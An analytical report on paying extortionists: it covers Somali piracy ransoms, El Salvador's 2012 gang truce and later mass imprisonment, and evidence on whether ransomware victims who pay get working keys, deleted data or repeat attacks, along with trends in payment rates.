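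By the financiers' figures given above, piracy should still have been profitable. But reported attacks exclude expeditions that warships intercepted or that never found a suitable target, so an expedition's real chance of success was lower than the success rate of reported attacks. Pirate crews also faced a growing risk of being shot or imprisoned, so financiers may have had the money to continue but found it harder to recruit.

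International navies were already patrolling by 2009, but hijackings rose for another year. The number of naval forces stayed largely stable in 2011 and 2012, so a larger fleet cannot explain the collapse in hijackings. More aggressive tactics could have contributed, as naval forces attacked a target on land for the first time in 2012. Patrols might also have worked better once guards could hold pirates off until a warship arrived.

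Shipping companies also sailed faster and took longer routes to avoid attacks. They did both less in 2012, when spending on extra speed fell by 43%, yet attacks kept falling. These measures are therefore unlikely to explain that year's decline.

The evidence that changes ashore reduced piracy is weaker. More than 99% of the money spent on fighting piracy in 2012 went on short-term measures, nearly all of them at sea, and foreign spending on jobs and government in Somalia was too small to explain much of the decline. In December 2012 the maritime police of Puntland, a semi-autonomous region of Somalia, freed the crew of the Iceberg I after almost three years in captivity, reportedly without a ransom, but most of the decline had happened by then. Local opposition to pirates may have mattered earlier.

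Bellish concludes that no single policy caused the decline. Guards, new industry guidelines and tougher naval tactics all spread within about two years, so their separate effects are hard to measure.

### The return of piracy

The World Bank warned that the decline might be only temporary, because the financiers still had the money from earlier ransoms. Incidents began to increase again in late 2023 (Altawell 2026, *Cargo vessel hijacked off Somalia*). Pirates captured six commercial ships between April 21 and August 20, 2026 (Faruk 2026, *Somalian Pirates Hijack Oil Tanker Off Yemen in Latest Attack*, Associated Press). In the first half of the year, Somali pirates took 94% of the crew members seized by pirates worldwide. There are still far fewer hijackings than in 2010, when there were 50.

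Hilotin, in *Pirates near Somalia hijack cargo ship off Garacad*, cites analysts who attribute the piracy to a smaller naval presence, economic hardship on the coast and instability ashore. If they are right about the navies, the earlier measures suppressed piracy only while they made attacks difficult, because pirates still had reason to expect a ransom.

Negotiations still follow the old pattern. The hijackers who seized the tanker Eureka on May 2 demanded $10 million, dropped to $7 million, then returned to $10 million. Gabobe reports in *Somali Pirates Demand $10M Ransom for Oil Tanker Owned by Emirati Company* that clan elders said the pirates were frustrated by the slow pace of the talks. Delay can therefore raise a demand, at least for a while.

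Pirates used the hijacked ship Sward to capture two Iranian fishing boats and a cargo vessel before releasing it and its 17 crew members in September. allAfrica's *Somali Pirates Release Hijacked Ship and Crew* (2026) reports that pirates still held four commercial ships. Security sources said the pirates had received a ransom for the Sward, but Puntland's security officials and Somalia's federal government disagreed over whether ransoms or military pressure had freed the captured ships.

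## The gang truce in El Salvador, 2012 to 2014

In 2012 the government of El Salvador tried to reduce future attacks by giving benefits to imprisoned gang leaders, who told their members to kill fewer people. This differed from the ransoms shipowners paid to Somali pirates, which freed the ships being held but did not protect later ships.

The two main gangs, Mara Salvatrucha (MS-13) and Barrio 18, fought over neighbourhoods where they could extort money from businesses and residents. Under the truce, the government gave them concessions in exchange for restraint. This did not begin as extortion of the government, because the gangs already had other reasons to kill each other. The danger was that they would learn to use killings to win concessions.

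### The bargain

In November 2011 President Mauricio Funes appointed David Munguía Payés, a retired general, as security minister. Munguía Payés promised to cut homicides by at least 30%. He publicly supported repression, but he also let two mediators into the high-security prison at Zacatecoluca to talk to gang leaders, according to *The Politics of Violence Reduction* (van der Borgh and Savenije, 2019). The mediators were Raúl Mijango, a former guerrilla commander and a friend of the minister, and Fabio Colindres, the Catholic bishop to the armed forces.

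The government moved about 30 gang leaders to lower-security prisons, according to the HKS Student Policy Review, a Harvard journal. It also agreed to take the army out of the prisons and improve conditions there. Katz, Hedberg and Amaya (2016), in *Gang truce for violence prevention, El Salvador*, add that the leaders received special visits and were allowed to communicate with people outside. In return the leaders promised to reduce killings, stop attacking police and soldiers, stop recruiting children and reduce violence against women. No written agreement is known to exist, and rumours persist that the leaders also received money.

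The transfers rewarded the leaders and also enabled them to keep their promise. Mijango said that an agreement within the gangs needed the consent of about 90 people, whom the leaders could not easily reach from Zacatecoluca. The government let the leaders decide how to enforce the truce. Mijango's staff of about 25, including gang representatives, settled disputes that threatened it.

The government could check compliance by counting homicides, which fell at once from almost 14 a day to five. The police and the state forensic institute kept separate counts, and Katz and colleagues found that the two agreed almost perfectly. From July 2012 the Organization of American States acted as guarantor of the process, and in October the Red Cross set up a mission to monitor prison conditions, according to the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources.

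Some critics suspected that the gangs were still killing people but hiding the bodies. Recorded disappearances rose slightly, from 8.1 to 9.4 per 100,000 residents in the average municipality, but the difference was not statistically significant. After allowing for earlier trends, Katz and colleagues estimated that the truce had reduced disappearances. Hidden bodies are therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall in homicides.

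### How many lives did the truce save?

El Salvador's homicide rate fell from 69.2 per 100,000 people in 2011 to 41.2 in 2012. To separate the truce's effect from other causes, Katz and colleagues compared monthly homicides in all 262 municipalities in the 26 months before the truce began and the 22 months after. They adjusted for existing trends, seasons, poverty and other local conditions, and estimated that the truce cut the homicide rate by 39% to 45%.

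This comparison did not include a second country, so something else that changed in March 2012 could in principle explain the result. But homicides fell very suddenly, and they fell more where imprisoned leaders probably had more influence. In municipalities with 10 imprisoned MS-13 members per 100,000 residents, homicides fell by almost 40%. In those with 400 per 100,000, they fell by about 70%. Katz and colleagues found no such pattern for Barrio 18, perhaps because it had split into rival factions whose leaders had less control.

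They also calculated that the truce had prevented about 5,500 homicides by the end of 2013, but this assumes that killings would otherwise have continued to rise steeply. Monthly homicides averaged 354 before the truce and 218 during it, a difference of 136 a month, or about 3,000 over 22 months. For the truce to have prevented 5,500 homicides, the monthly average without it would have had to be about 468, a third more than before.

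The study also ended before the worst violence. Support for the truce collapsed in May 2013, when the Constitutional Court ruled that a general could not be security minister. The new minister, Ricardo Perdomo, stopped the meetings between rival leaders and ended their contact with the mediators. El Salvador's Catholic bishops criticised the truce that month, and the main presidential candidates turned against it. Homicides were close to their pre-truce level by the middle of 2014, and in 2015 they reached 103 per 100,000 people, the highest rate in the world.

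Jones and Lloyd (2025) included this later period in *Killing as Capital*. They used difference-in-differences, the same method as the study of ransoms in the Sahel, to estimate how many homicides the truce prevented or caused. The monthly figures in the table are their totals divided by the number of months in each period.

| Period | State of the truce | Estimated effect on homicides | Effect per month |
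|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 – April 2013 | In force | 1,130 fewer | 81 fewer |
| May 2013 – January 2015 | Government withdrawing its concessions | 551 fewer | 26 fewer |
| February 2015 – December 2016 | Revoked | 2,250 more | 98 more |
| Whole period | – | 569 more | – |

By this estimate, the truce led to more deaths than it prevented. But the total depends on how long the truce lasted. Seven more months at the first period's rate would have offset the extra deaths, provided that the violence afterwards had been no worse. The total also depends on the assumption about what would have happened without the truce. If homicides would have risen as steeply as the 5,500 figure implies, the truce saved more lives than estimated while it lasted, and some of the later killings would have happened anyway.

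### Extortion during the peace

Extortion was the gangs' main source of income. Shopkeepers and bus drivers had to make regular payments, known as *renta*. Neither account of the terms includes a promise to stop the extortion. In April 2013 the chief public prosecutor called the truce a "false and hypocritical negotiation" and said the gangs were still extorting and murdering people.

Police recorded fewer extortions during the truce than before, but Katz and colleagues found no significant change once they allowed for earlier trends. Their figures do not separate bus companies from other victims and cover only cases known to the police. Salvadorans rarely report extortion, so a fall could mean that gangs were demanding money less often or that victims were more afraid to report it.

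A company's own accounts are more reliable. *Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 51,576 payments to gangs by a large distributor of groceries, medicines and other goods. Before delivering in gang territory, its drivers met a gang representative and phoned the company's security team, which confirmed and recorded the amount. The average payment was about $8. On days when a truck's driver had to pay, the payments totaled about $16, roughly half the daily cost of employing the driver.

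The records begin in March 2012, the month the truce started, so they cannot be used to tell whether it changed what the company paid. Brown and colleagues instead studied a March 2016 pact in which the gangs agreed, without government mediators, to respect each other's territory. Homicides fell by nearly half within three months.

The pact should have mattered most where both gangs had been fighting. To identify these places, Brown and colleagues calculated a concentration index for each municipality,

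HHI = m² + b²

where m and b are the shares of gang homicides committed by MS-13 and Barrio 18 in the three years before the pact. The index is 0.5 if each gang committed half the killings, 0.82 if one committed 90%, and 1 if one committed them all. The quarter of municipalities with the highest scores, where one gang was already dominant, served as the comparison group. Payments in the two groups had followed similar trends before the pact.

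Afterwards, the amount paid rose by 20% to 25% in the contested municipalities relative to the others, while the number of payments did not change. The increase took about four months to become clear and was larger, at 35%, in more developed areas. Much of the cost was passed on to customers. Retail prices of medicines rose by 8%, and hospital visits for chronic conditions that require regular medication rose by 9%.

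Brown and colleagues explain the increase with a model in which fighting a rival makes extortion harder to collect. If the two gangs fight equally hard, neither gains territory, and both have fewer people free to threaten drivers. When they stop fighting, each can charge as much as a gang with no rival. Arrests for gang-related threats rose after the pact, which fits this account. Household incomes did not rise noticeably, so the gangs were probably not charging more just because customers had become richer.

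The evidence comes from one company, and the government made no concession in 2016, so the evidence does not show how the 2012 concessions affected extortion. It does suggest that peace between gangs can reduce killing while making extortion more profitable. In 2016 only the amounts extorted changed, so a similar increase in 2012 could have been absent from counts of extortion cases.

### Killing as leverage

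The government could use concessions to reduce killings more easily than to end extortion. Imprisoned leaders could order their members to stop killing, and the government could see within days whether they had obeyed. Extortion was mostly hidden, and the gangs would have lost their income if they had given it up.

But leaders with enough control to reduce killings could also increase them. Jones and Lloyd argue that once the government had shown it would make concessions in return for fewer deaths, each killing became a way to press it to negotiate again. If they are right, the truce turned violence that had mostly served other purposes into extortion of the state. El Salvador Now's *Did El Salvador's Gang Truce Lead to More Violence?* (2025), a reprint of an article from the news organisation InSight Crime, confirms that the gangs met officials of the two main parties to seek more concessions.

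Jones and Lloyd found that after the truce, homicides rose more in municipalities with one dominant gang than in those with rival gangs. Revenge between gangs should have produced the opposite pattern, but their data do not show who most of the victims were. Police and soldiers were also killing suspected gang members during the government's crackdown, and it is unclear how many of the additional deaths they caused.

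The 2016 pact also fits the leverage account poorly. Gangs killing to win concessions would have had little reason to stop before they got any, unless they feared the tougher measures the government was then debating. According to Brown and colleagues, the fall in gang homicides after the pact came mainly in contested municipalities. This implies that many of the earlier killings were part of the war between the gangs. Leverage probably explains some of the violence of 2015, but how much is unknown.

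Withdrawing the concessions may also have done more damage than granting them. Homicides stayed below the estimated no-truce level while the government was withdrawing the concessions and rose above it only after full revocation, as one would expect if the gangs kept to the deal as long as they hoped to save it. This does not show what would have happened if the government had kept its word, because the gangs might have demanded more each year.

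### Did the truce strengthen the gangs?

Mijango claimed the truce saved more than 4,000 lives. In 2013 the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Mediating criminal violence* called it imperfectly managed and fragile but a considerable achievement. Critics said it gave criminals legitimacy and room to organise. Both judgements can be correct, because the truce worked by strengthening the leaders' control over their members. Van der Borgh and Savenije found that links between the imprisoned leaders and members on the streets became more hierarchical and effective. Perdomo's restrictions later made it much harder for the leaders to communicate with those members, so the stronger links may not have lasted.

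Truces elsewhere have often had similar results. Katz and colleagues cite a 1992 truce in Los Angeles, where homicides fell by 35% in the first three months and then doubled over the next eight. A truce in Trinidad and Tobago also brought a short decline followed by more killing. A truce in one part of Jamaica made no significant difference there, while homicides rose in other areas.

Cruz and Durán-Martínez (2016), in *Hiding violence to deal with the state*, compare El Salvador with Medellín in Colombia. They argue that pacts can reduce homicides when the state manages the incentives and the criminal groups are cohesive enough to control violence. These conditions explain how a truce can start, but El Salvador also needed a government able to keep its promises after a change of minister. Funes gave the truce little public support, and no law protected the people who carried it out.

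A court later sentenced Mijango to 13 years in prison, which Conciliation Resources describes as punishment for his mediation. Harper's (2019) reports that prosecutors had charged him with conspiring with gang members to extort a food distribution company, and that he called the accusation baseless and politically motivated. Whether or not the charge was true, his imprisonment gives future mediators a reason to refuse the role.

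Ecuador went further than El Salvador. After a police chief mediated a truce in Guayaquil in 2005, the government extended the process nationally, gave several gangs legal status as cultural associations, and offered their members jobs and education. Homicides fell by 68% between 2008 and 2017. An economic boom paid for these programmes and may have reduced violence in other ways, so the fall cannot be attributed to the process alone. Violence surged again from 2018, largely because of groups that had not taken part.

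### Mass imprisonment

Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in 2019, promising to retake territory from the gangs. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Lethal Negotiations* (2022) found signs that his government was secretly offering prison benefits in exchange for less violence and electoral support. Homicides halved, but in late March 2022 gangs killed 87 people in three days. Meléndez-Sánchez argues in *What's Behind the Spike of Violence in El Salvador?* (2022) that criminal groups had learned "to play the politics of violence".

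This time the government responded with mass arrests under a state of emergency. The prison population grew by 150% within a year (Santos, Silverio-Murillo and colleagues, 2026, *Crime Impacts of El Salvador's Crackdown Policy*). *A Bayesian spatio-temporal model of variation in homicide rates for El Salvador* reports a homicide rate of 2.4 per 100,000 in 2023. But the rate had already dropped to 38.2 by 2019, and homicides then halved before the arrests began, so most of the decline since 2015 came before the arrests.

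Imprisonment on this scale can reduce killing by removing the people who would carry out threats, even if people still expect to gain as much from making them. Earlier, smaller waves of arrests did not have this effect. The political scientist José Miguel Cruz told the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) that extortion increased after those arrests, as prisoners demanded money from gang members outside and used mobile phones to extort the public themselves.

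Conciliation Resources says Bukele abandoned the rule of law and jailed one in every fifty adults. About 500 people had died in prison by March 2026.

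## What happens to ransomware victims who pay

A company that pays a ransomware gang may never find out whether the gang kept its promise, whereas the Salvadoran government could count homicides every day to see whether the country's gangs were keeping theirs.

Gangs sell victims a key that unlocks their files and a promise to delete data copied from their systems. Double extortion means demanding money for both. Some gangs no longer lock files and charge only for the promise.

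### Keys and deletion promises

Before paying, a victim can check that the gang has a key by asking it to decrypt a few files. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a chat in which the Akira gang demanded $1 million and offered to decrypt two or three small files as proof. The victim still has to trust the gang to hand over the key, but finds out soon after paying whether it works on the whole network.

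Most victims who pay receive a decryption key. *Ransomware* (2022) reports that 98% of companies that paid in the second half of 2019 got one. Meurs and colleagues studied 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023, using records from the Dutch police and a firm that helps victims respond to attacks. Among the organisations that paid, 2.5% never received a key, and 6.7% received one that was incomplete, late or unusable at first. Some of these failures are accidental. According to *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021), flaws in the ransomware can leave files unreadable even with the right key.

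Victims who get a decryption key may still not recover everything. In a 2024 survey by the security company Cybereason, only 47% of organisations that had paid recovered their data and services uncorrupted, according to Decision Marketing's *Ransomware victims who pay up are nearly all hit again*.

Victims have no comparable way to test a promise to delete stolen data, because data are easy to copy and the victim cannot inspect every computer that might hold a copy. A video of the gang deleting files shows only that it deleted one copy. Unless the data turn up later, the victim never learns whether the gang kept its promise.

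### Stolen data after a payment

LockBit was a ransomware business whose operators supplied software to affiliates, who carried out the attacks. In February 2024, an international police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency took over its systems. *NCA leads international investigation targeting world's most harmful ransomware group* reports that some of the data on those systems belonged to victims who had paid. The agency added in May that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after a payment. The headline of *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them?* (2024) claims that even the affiliates did not know this. If so, some of them may have sincerely promised deletions that the operators never carried out.

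Many lawyers and incident responders had recommended paying LockBit because they assumed it had a strong financial reason to keep its word. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* calls this assumption a critical flaw in the advice. Coveware has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells incident response to extorted companies and belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software. The police discovery that LockBit kept data after victims paid refuted the belief that it deleted them. The advisers had also thought that LockBit rarely published data after a payment, and they could still have been right about that, because a gang can keep data without publishing them.

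In two other cases, somebody made a new demand after the ransom was paid. Ransomware disabled Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments across the United States, in February 2024. Andrew Witty, the chief executive of its parent company UnitedHealth, told a Senate committee that he had decided to pay. The ransom was $22 million. The gang, known as ALPHV or BlackCat, then shut down. One of its affiliates said on a criminal forum that the gang had kept the whole payment and that he still had the data. In April another group, RansomHub, demanded money and published what it said were samples of the data.

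PowerSchool, an American company whose software holds school records, paid after a theft of pupils' and teachers' data in December 2024. The thief provided a video that supposedly showed the data being deleted. In May 2025, school districts in the United States and Canada that were PowerSchool customers received new demands. PowerSchool said the samples matched the data stolen in December, so it did not believe there had been a second break-in.

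*Украденные токены и двойное вымогательство* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Xakep, describes an attack on Klue, a Canadian company that helps sales teams study their competitors. On June 11, 2026, attackers used a compromised access token to plant code in Klue's systems. The code collected more tokens, which worked like logins to customers' sales records. A new group called Icarus named Klue as a victim on June 19 and soon published data from some of Klue's customers. By June 24, Klue had told customers that Icarus had agreed to delete the data, according to SpyCloud's *The Klue Breach, SocGholish Cleanup, and AI Cybercrime Slop*.

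A second group then listed 195 Klue customers, demanded money from them and claimed that Klue had paid Icarus. The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it* reports that the news site TechCrunch could not verify this claim, and Coveware says only that a payment was "purportedly made". Icarus asked Klue to tell its customers not to pay the second group.

Accounts of the second group differ. SpyCloud describes its members as rogue Icarus affiliates. Xakep says they broke into Icarus's systems, while The Next Web reports that they exploited a mistake by the Icarus operator. Icarus believed the second group had only samples of some customers' data, but according to Xakep, victims could not tell who held complete copies. If the second group did steal the data from Icarus, the customers would have faced a new demand even if Icarus had deleted all its own copies.

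These cases show several ways a deal to delete stolen data can fail, but not how often such deals fail, because payments that end the matter rarely make the news.

### Are payers more likely to suffer another attack?

Surveys suggest that many victims who pay are attacked again, but their estimates vary widely. Halcyon, which sells anti-ransomware software, reports in *Majority of Organizations Who Paid Ransom Demand Attacked Again* that 80% of organisations that paid "got hit again, often by the same crew". The headline of Paubox's *Third of ransom payers face second extortion demand* gives a much lower figure, but it covers only second extortion demands. Decision Marketing's "nearly all" comes from Cybereason's survey of more than 1,000 cybersecurity professionals. In that survey, 84% of organisations had agreed to pay after a breach, far more than in incident responders' records, so the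 respondents may not have been typical victims.

Halcyon's 80% figure covers only organisations that paid. Telling whether paying made another attack more likely would require the rate for similar organisations that refused, measured over the same period and with the same definition of an attack. That definition should distinguish a blocked phishing email from an attack that locks a hospital's systems.

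Even when victims who paid are compared with victims who refused, weak security could explain why those who paid were attacked again more often. Suppose that 60% of weakly defended firms and 20% of well-defended firms suffer a second attack, whether or not they paid, and that weakly defended firms are more likely to pay. Firms that paid would then have a higher rate of repeat attacks even though paying had no effect.

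| | 100 payers | 100 refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly defended firms | 80 | 30 |
| Well-defended firms | 20 | 70 |
| Second attacks on weakly defended firms | 48 | 18 |
| Second attacks on well-defended firms | 4 | 14 |
| All second attacks | 52 | 32 |

The payers suffer 20 more second attacks than the refusers, although paying had no effect on anyone.

Payment could also raise the risk of another attack by making repairs seem less urgent. Most ransomware attacks begin with stolen login details, according to industry reports that Meurs and colleagues cite. A firm that refuses to pay may have to rebuild its network and may change every password in the process, whereas a firm that buys a decryption key can resume work while intruders can still get in with the old passwords. Someone who had never heard of the payment could then attack it again, and better repairs would protect it from that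 attacker more than a reputation for refusing to pay.

In *Ransomware targeting individuals and small businesses*, Voce and Morgan (2025) examined 331 Australian victims and concluded that payments "increase the chances of repeat victimisation". In the 12 months before the survey, 51.7% of victims had received more than one ransom message. Of these repeat victims, 21.5% had paid in a separate incident that year.

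The second figure is the share of repeat victims who had paid, but the claim is about the share of payers who became repeat victims, which also depends on how many one-time victims paid. The table shows what the Australian figures would imply under three assumptions.

| Share of one-time victims who paid | Payers who became repeat victims | Non-payers who became repeat victims |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 48% |
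| 21.5% | 52% | 52% |
| 30% | 43% | 55% |

The same survey figures could therefore make paying look dangerous, harmless or protective. Repeat victims also had more chances to pay, so a higher share of them would have paid at least once even if paying had no effect. Many of the messages reached people on mobile phones, often by email, text or chat, so the results may not apply to attacks on company networks.

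The Dutch records are better evidence about organisations. Meurs and colleagues, one of whom works for the Dutch police, found reinfections in 3.6% of the 481 cases, or about 17 victims. This figure combines payers and refusers, so it does not show which group fared worse, but it does limit how high the rate among payers could be. For example, if a quarter of the victims had paid, and every reinfected victim was among them, 14% of payers would have been reinfected.

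Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that Dutch victims report about 40% of attacks to the police. If the records also included only 40% of second attacks, the 14% would rise to about 35%, still far below 80%. Attacks after the records ended could raise the figure further. Either the surveys count much milder incidents, or they follow organisations for much longer, or their respondents are unusual.

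Meurs and colleagues found no evidence that re-extortion is common. Negotiations continued after payment in 7.6% of cases, and some of these may have concerned faulty keys rather than new demands. The data stop before the thefts from PowerSchool and Klue, so they provide little evidence about gangs that only steal data. The many warnings about re-extortion may be right, but Meurs and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had estimated how often it happens, and nobody has yet shown how much paying raises a victim's own risk.

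### Why a gang might keep its word

*Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a game about locked data to model a gang's need for later victims' trust. The attacker demands a ransom, and the victim pays, refuses or makes a counteroffer. Once paid, the attacker either releases the data, at a cost of c, or deletes them, at almost no cost.

His choice also affects his reputation. Let g be what he gains in future business by keeping his word, and l what he loses by cheating. He releases the data if

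g + l > c.

Proposition 1 covers attackers whose conduct nobody can track, so that g and l are close to zero. Releasing the data after payment would burden such an attacker without benefiting him, so he would take the money and not release it. In the only equilibrium, the victim foresees this and refuses to pay, and the attacker deletes the data because punishing a refusal makes his next threat more credible.

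Proposition 2 covers the case where the attacker's reputation is worth more than the cost of releasing the data to the victim. The victim then pays and the attacker releases the data if the ransom is below both the value of the data and the most the victim can afford. If the ransom is above either limit, the victim refuses and the attacker deletes the data.

Suppose that helping a victim unlock files costs the attacker $5,000 in work, and that a reputation for helping is worth $40,000 in future ransoms. The attacker helps because the reputation is worth more than the work. If later victims cannot learn whether he helped, he doesn't help and saves the $5,000.

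A stolen copy changes the calculation because later victims may never find out that he kept it. If a copy is worth K to the attacker, exposure would cost him L, and the chance of exposure is d, he has reason to delete it only if

dL > K.

If a copy of the data is worth $50,000 to an attacker and his reputation is worth $1 million, his reputation gives him enough reason to delete the copy only if the chance of exposure is above 5%. The actual chance may be much lower if he keeps the copy secretly. If he sends a second demand, the victim knows at once and can warn others. Concern for reputation should therefore deter second demands more than secret copies, which would explain how LockBit could keep data that victims had paid it to delete while re-extortion remained uncommon in the Dutch records.

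### What weakens a gang's reputation

A gang can cheat its victims and start again under another name. It can also stop protecting its reputation when it plans to quit, as ALPHV apparently did after the Change Healthcare payment. This resembles the last round of the chain-store game, when the incumbent has no future rivals to deter.

New groups have less reputation to lose by cheating victims who pay. GuidePoint Security's *Awkward Adolescence*, which draws on the company's own cases and talks with others in the industry, concludes that small, immature groups are substantially more likely to deceive victims, extort them again and supply tools that do not work. Groups with loose membership are also less likely to keep their word. Allison Nixon, a researcher who tracks one such group, the data-theft group SLSH, advises victims not to trust its promises to destroy data (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026).

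A large ransomware brand is hard to control because many people with different interests act in its name. LockBit had 194 affiliates before the police operation. In December 2022 it apologised for an attack on a children's hospital, gave the hospital a free key and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that the affiliate stayed, built 127 attacks and received several ransoms. Victims who relied on the apology would have overestimated LockBit's control over its affiliates.

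Affiliates can also profit in ways that damage the gang's reputation. Paubox's *Fake recovery service targets ransomware victims mid incident* explains that an affiliate receives only a percentage of an ordinary ransom but keeps all of a payment collected privately. ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Scam Group Claims It Can Help Delete Stolen Data* warns victims against paying anyone who offers to delete their stolen data for a fee. Whoever makes such an offer gets the money immediately, and the gang suffers when later victims stop trusting it.

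Honest gangs, in this narrow sense, also suffer from impostors. Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, model genuine attackers, who send a key after payment, and fake ones, who never do. Victims cannot tell them apart. In the simplest case, a victim with no backup pays a ransom r for data worth V only if

pV > r,

where p is the chance that the attacker is genuine. For data worth $500,000 and a ransom of $200,000, that chance must be above 40%. Every fake attacker lowers it for the rest. Fang and colleagues conclude that fakes may be more common than expected, because they can make so much money.

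Police can exploit the same weakness. During the 2024 operation, they publicised their findings on LockBit's website. Trend Micro's *Operation Cronos Aftermath* says this cast doubt on the gang's promises to delete stolen data. Insurers and incident responders can have the opposite effect if they track which gangs keep their promises. Zhang and colleagues suggest that insurers or other trusted parties could keep such a record. It would help victims avoid cheats, but it would also give gangs the reputation they need to get paid.

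### Talking without paying

Even a victim that never pays can use negotiation to gain time to restore its systems. Meurs and colleagues say experienced negotiators know that gangs rarely enforce their threats to double the ransom after 48 hours.

In the Dutch cases, victims who negotiated longer were less likely to pay. This may be because negotiating gave them time to recover, or because victims who were already recovering could wait. Victims with fully usable backups were much less likely to pay. Meurs and colleagues also examined 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 gangs. In these, victims who exchanged more messages were more likely to get a discount. They were also more likely to pay, probably because victims who send dozens of messages about the price have already decided to pay.

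Delay reduces what a key is worth. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, its value after t days is

v(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ ℓ(s) ds,

where ℓ(s) is the loss on day s if the data stay locked. If the victim would lose $20,000 a day for 50 days, the key is worth $1 million at first and $800,000 after ten days. But the victim has lost the other $200,000 by then. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise a victim who intends to pay to settle quickly. Waiting makes more sense for a victim who can restore the data without help, or whose systems still work because the gang only copied files. Such a victim can use the time to find out what is missing and warn the people affected, after which the gang's silence is worth less.

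Questions can also reveal a bluff. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, describe attackers' claims about stolen data as ambiguous and often deceptive. In the Akira chat, the gang first said it was preparing a list of the data it had taken. When the victim asked what files it had, the gang answered that it had none, so the victim could bargain over the decryption key alone. Asking questions is also risky, because the gang can learn from the victim's replies how worried the victim is and how much it might pay.

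Klue suggested that customers in contact with the second group ask for a random sample of their data. A group with only a few files can display the most alarming ones, but it would struggle to produce records selected at random. Even a convincing sample shows only that this group has the data, not how many other copies exist or what paying this group would prevent.

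## Fewer ransomware victims pay, but attacks have not fallen

Most ransomware victims now refuse to pay, partly because gangs have often broken their promises to delete stolen data. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms that looked alike to attackers, each refusal slightly reduced the chance of attack for all of them. Ransomware tests that assumption, because the share of victims who pay has fallen by about two thirds since 2019, yet recorded attacks have reached new highs.

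### How many victims pay?

Coveware publishes the share of its own clients who pay ransoms. Its *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) gives 77% for 2019, while Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore* cites a Coveware peak of about 85% that year. The first figure may cover the whole year and the second only its worst quarter. The quarterly rate averaged 30% in 2024 and 24% in 2025. It was 23% in the first quarter of 2026 and then fell to a record low, but Coveware does not give the number. Among clients threatened only with publication of stolen data, 15% paid. In the third quarter, fewer than one client in four paid, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

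Other sources give very different rates. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security company's survey of 2,158 organisations hit in the previous year, reports that 48% of those whose data was encrypted paid. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks, so these payers made up about 27% of all the organisations surveyed, plus any that paid only to stop the attackers publishing their data.

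The different denominator does not explain the whole gap. In the last quarter of 2025, about 20% of all Coveware's clients paid, as did about 25% of those who faced data theft alone. Data theft alone made up about a third of its cases, which implies that only about 18% of clients with encrypted data paid, well under half of Sophos's figure for the same kind of victim. Coveware's clients have hired a specialist that advises against most payments, and Coveware warns that its cases are not a representative sample. Sophos's rate has averaged about 50% over four years, so its surveys show no broad shift towards refusing to pay among victims with encrypted data.

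Payment became more common among clients of S-RM, another firm that helps victims respond to attacks. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that 24% of S-RM's clients paid in 2025, up from 14% in 2024.

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's earlier rates as 79% for 2022, 72% for 2023 and 64% for 2024. A fall from 64% to 28% in one year is unlikely to reflect only a change in victims' behaviour, because Coveware's rate fell by only six points in that time and S-RM's rose. Chainalysis attributes the record low to the growth in attacks claimed by gangs, so it probably compares the payments it can trace with those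 claims.

The lowest payment rate comes from public statements. DCOD (2026), a French-language security site, describes a Ransomnews analysis of incidents since 2018. The victim's decision became public in 1,748 of them, and 244 of those victims (14%) had paid. In the first eight months of 2026, just under 9% had paid. Victims who pay have more reason to keep quiet, so these figures must understate how many pay.

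| Source | Victims counted | Period | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its clients | 2025 | 24% |
| S-RM | Its clients | 2025 | 24% |
| Chainalysis | Probably those claimed by gangs | 2025 | 28% |
| Sophos | Surveyed organisations with encrypted data | 2026 survey | 48% |
| Ransomnews | Those whose decision became public | January–August 2026 | Just under 9% |

### What leak sites count

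Most counts of attacks come from leak sites, where gangs name their victims and threaten to publish stolen data. The number of victims claimed on these sites rose by 50% in 2025 and kept rising. The security company Check Point counted 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, its highest quarterly total. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627, up 61% from a year earlier. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) also reports new highs.

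These figures come from the attackers' own claims. Victims had confirmed only 247 of the 2,627 attacks in Comparitech's count. Many of the rest are probably real, since victims often stay silent, but some groups repost old victims or copy names from other gangs' sites. For example, a group called DeadLock listed most of its victims in one batch in July 2026, and these seem to have been older cases.

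Leak sites also leave out many victims who pay quickly. SANS Institute's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* points out that more names may appear because more victims refuse to pay. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 firms and list only those that don't pay. If the share that pays falls from half to a quarter, the list grows by 50%, from 500 names to 750, with no additional attacks.

The fall in payment was probably too small to explain the 50% increase in names. If 30% of victims paid in 2024 and 24% in 2025, as Coveware's figures suggest, that change alone would have increased the number of names by only about 9%. Most of the increase must have come from more attacks, or from more false and repeated claims.

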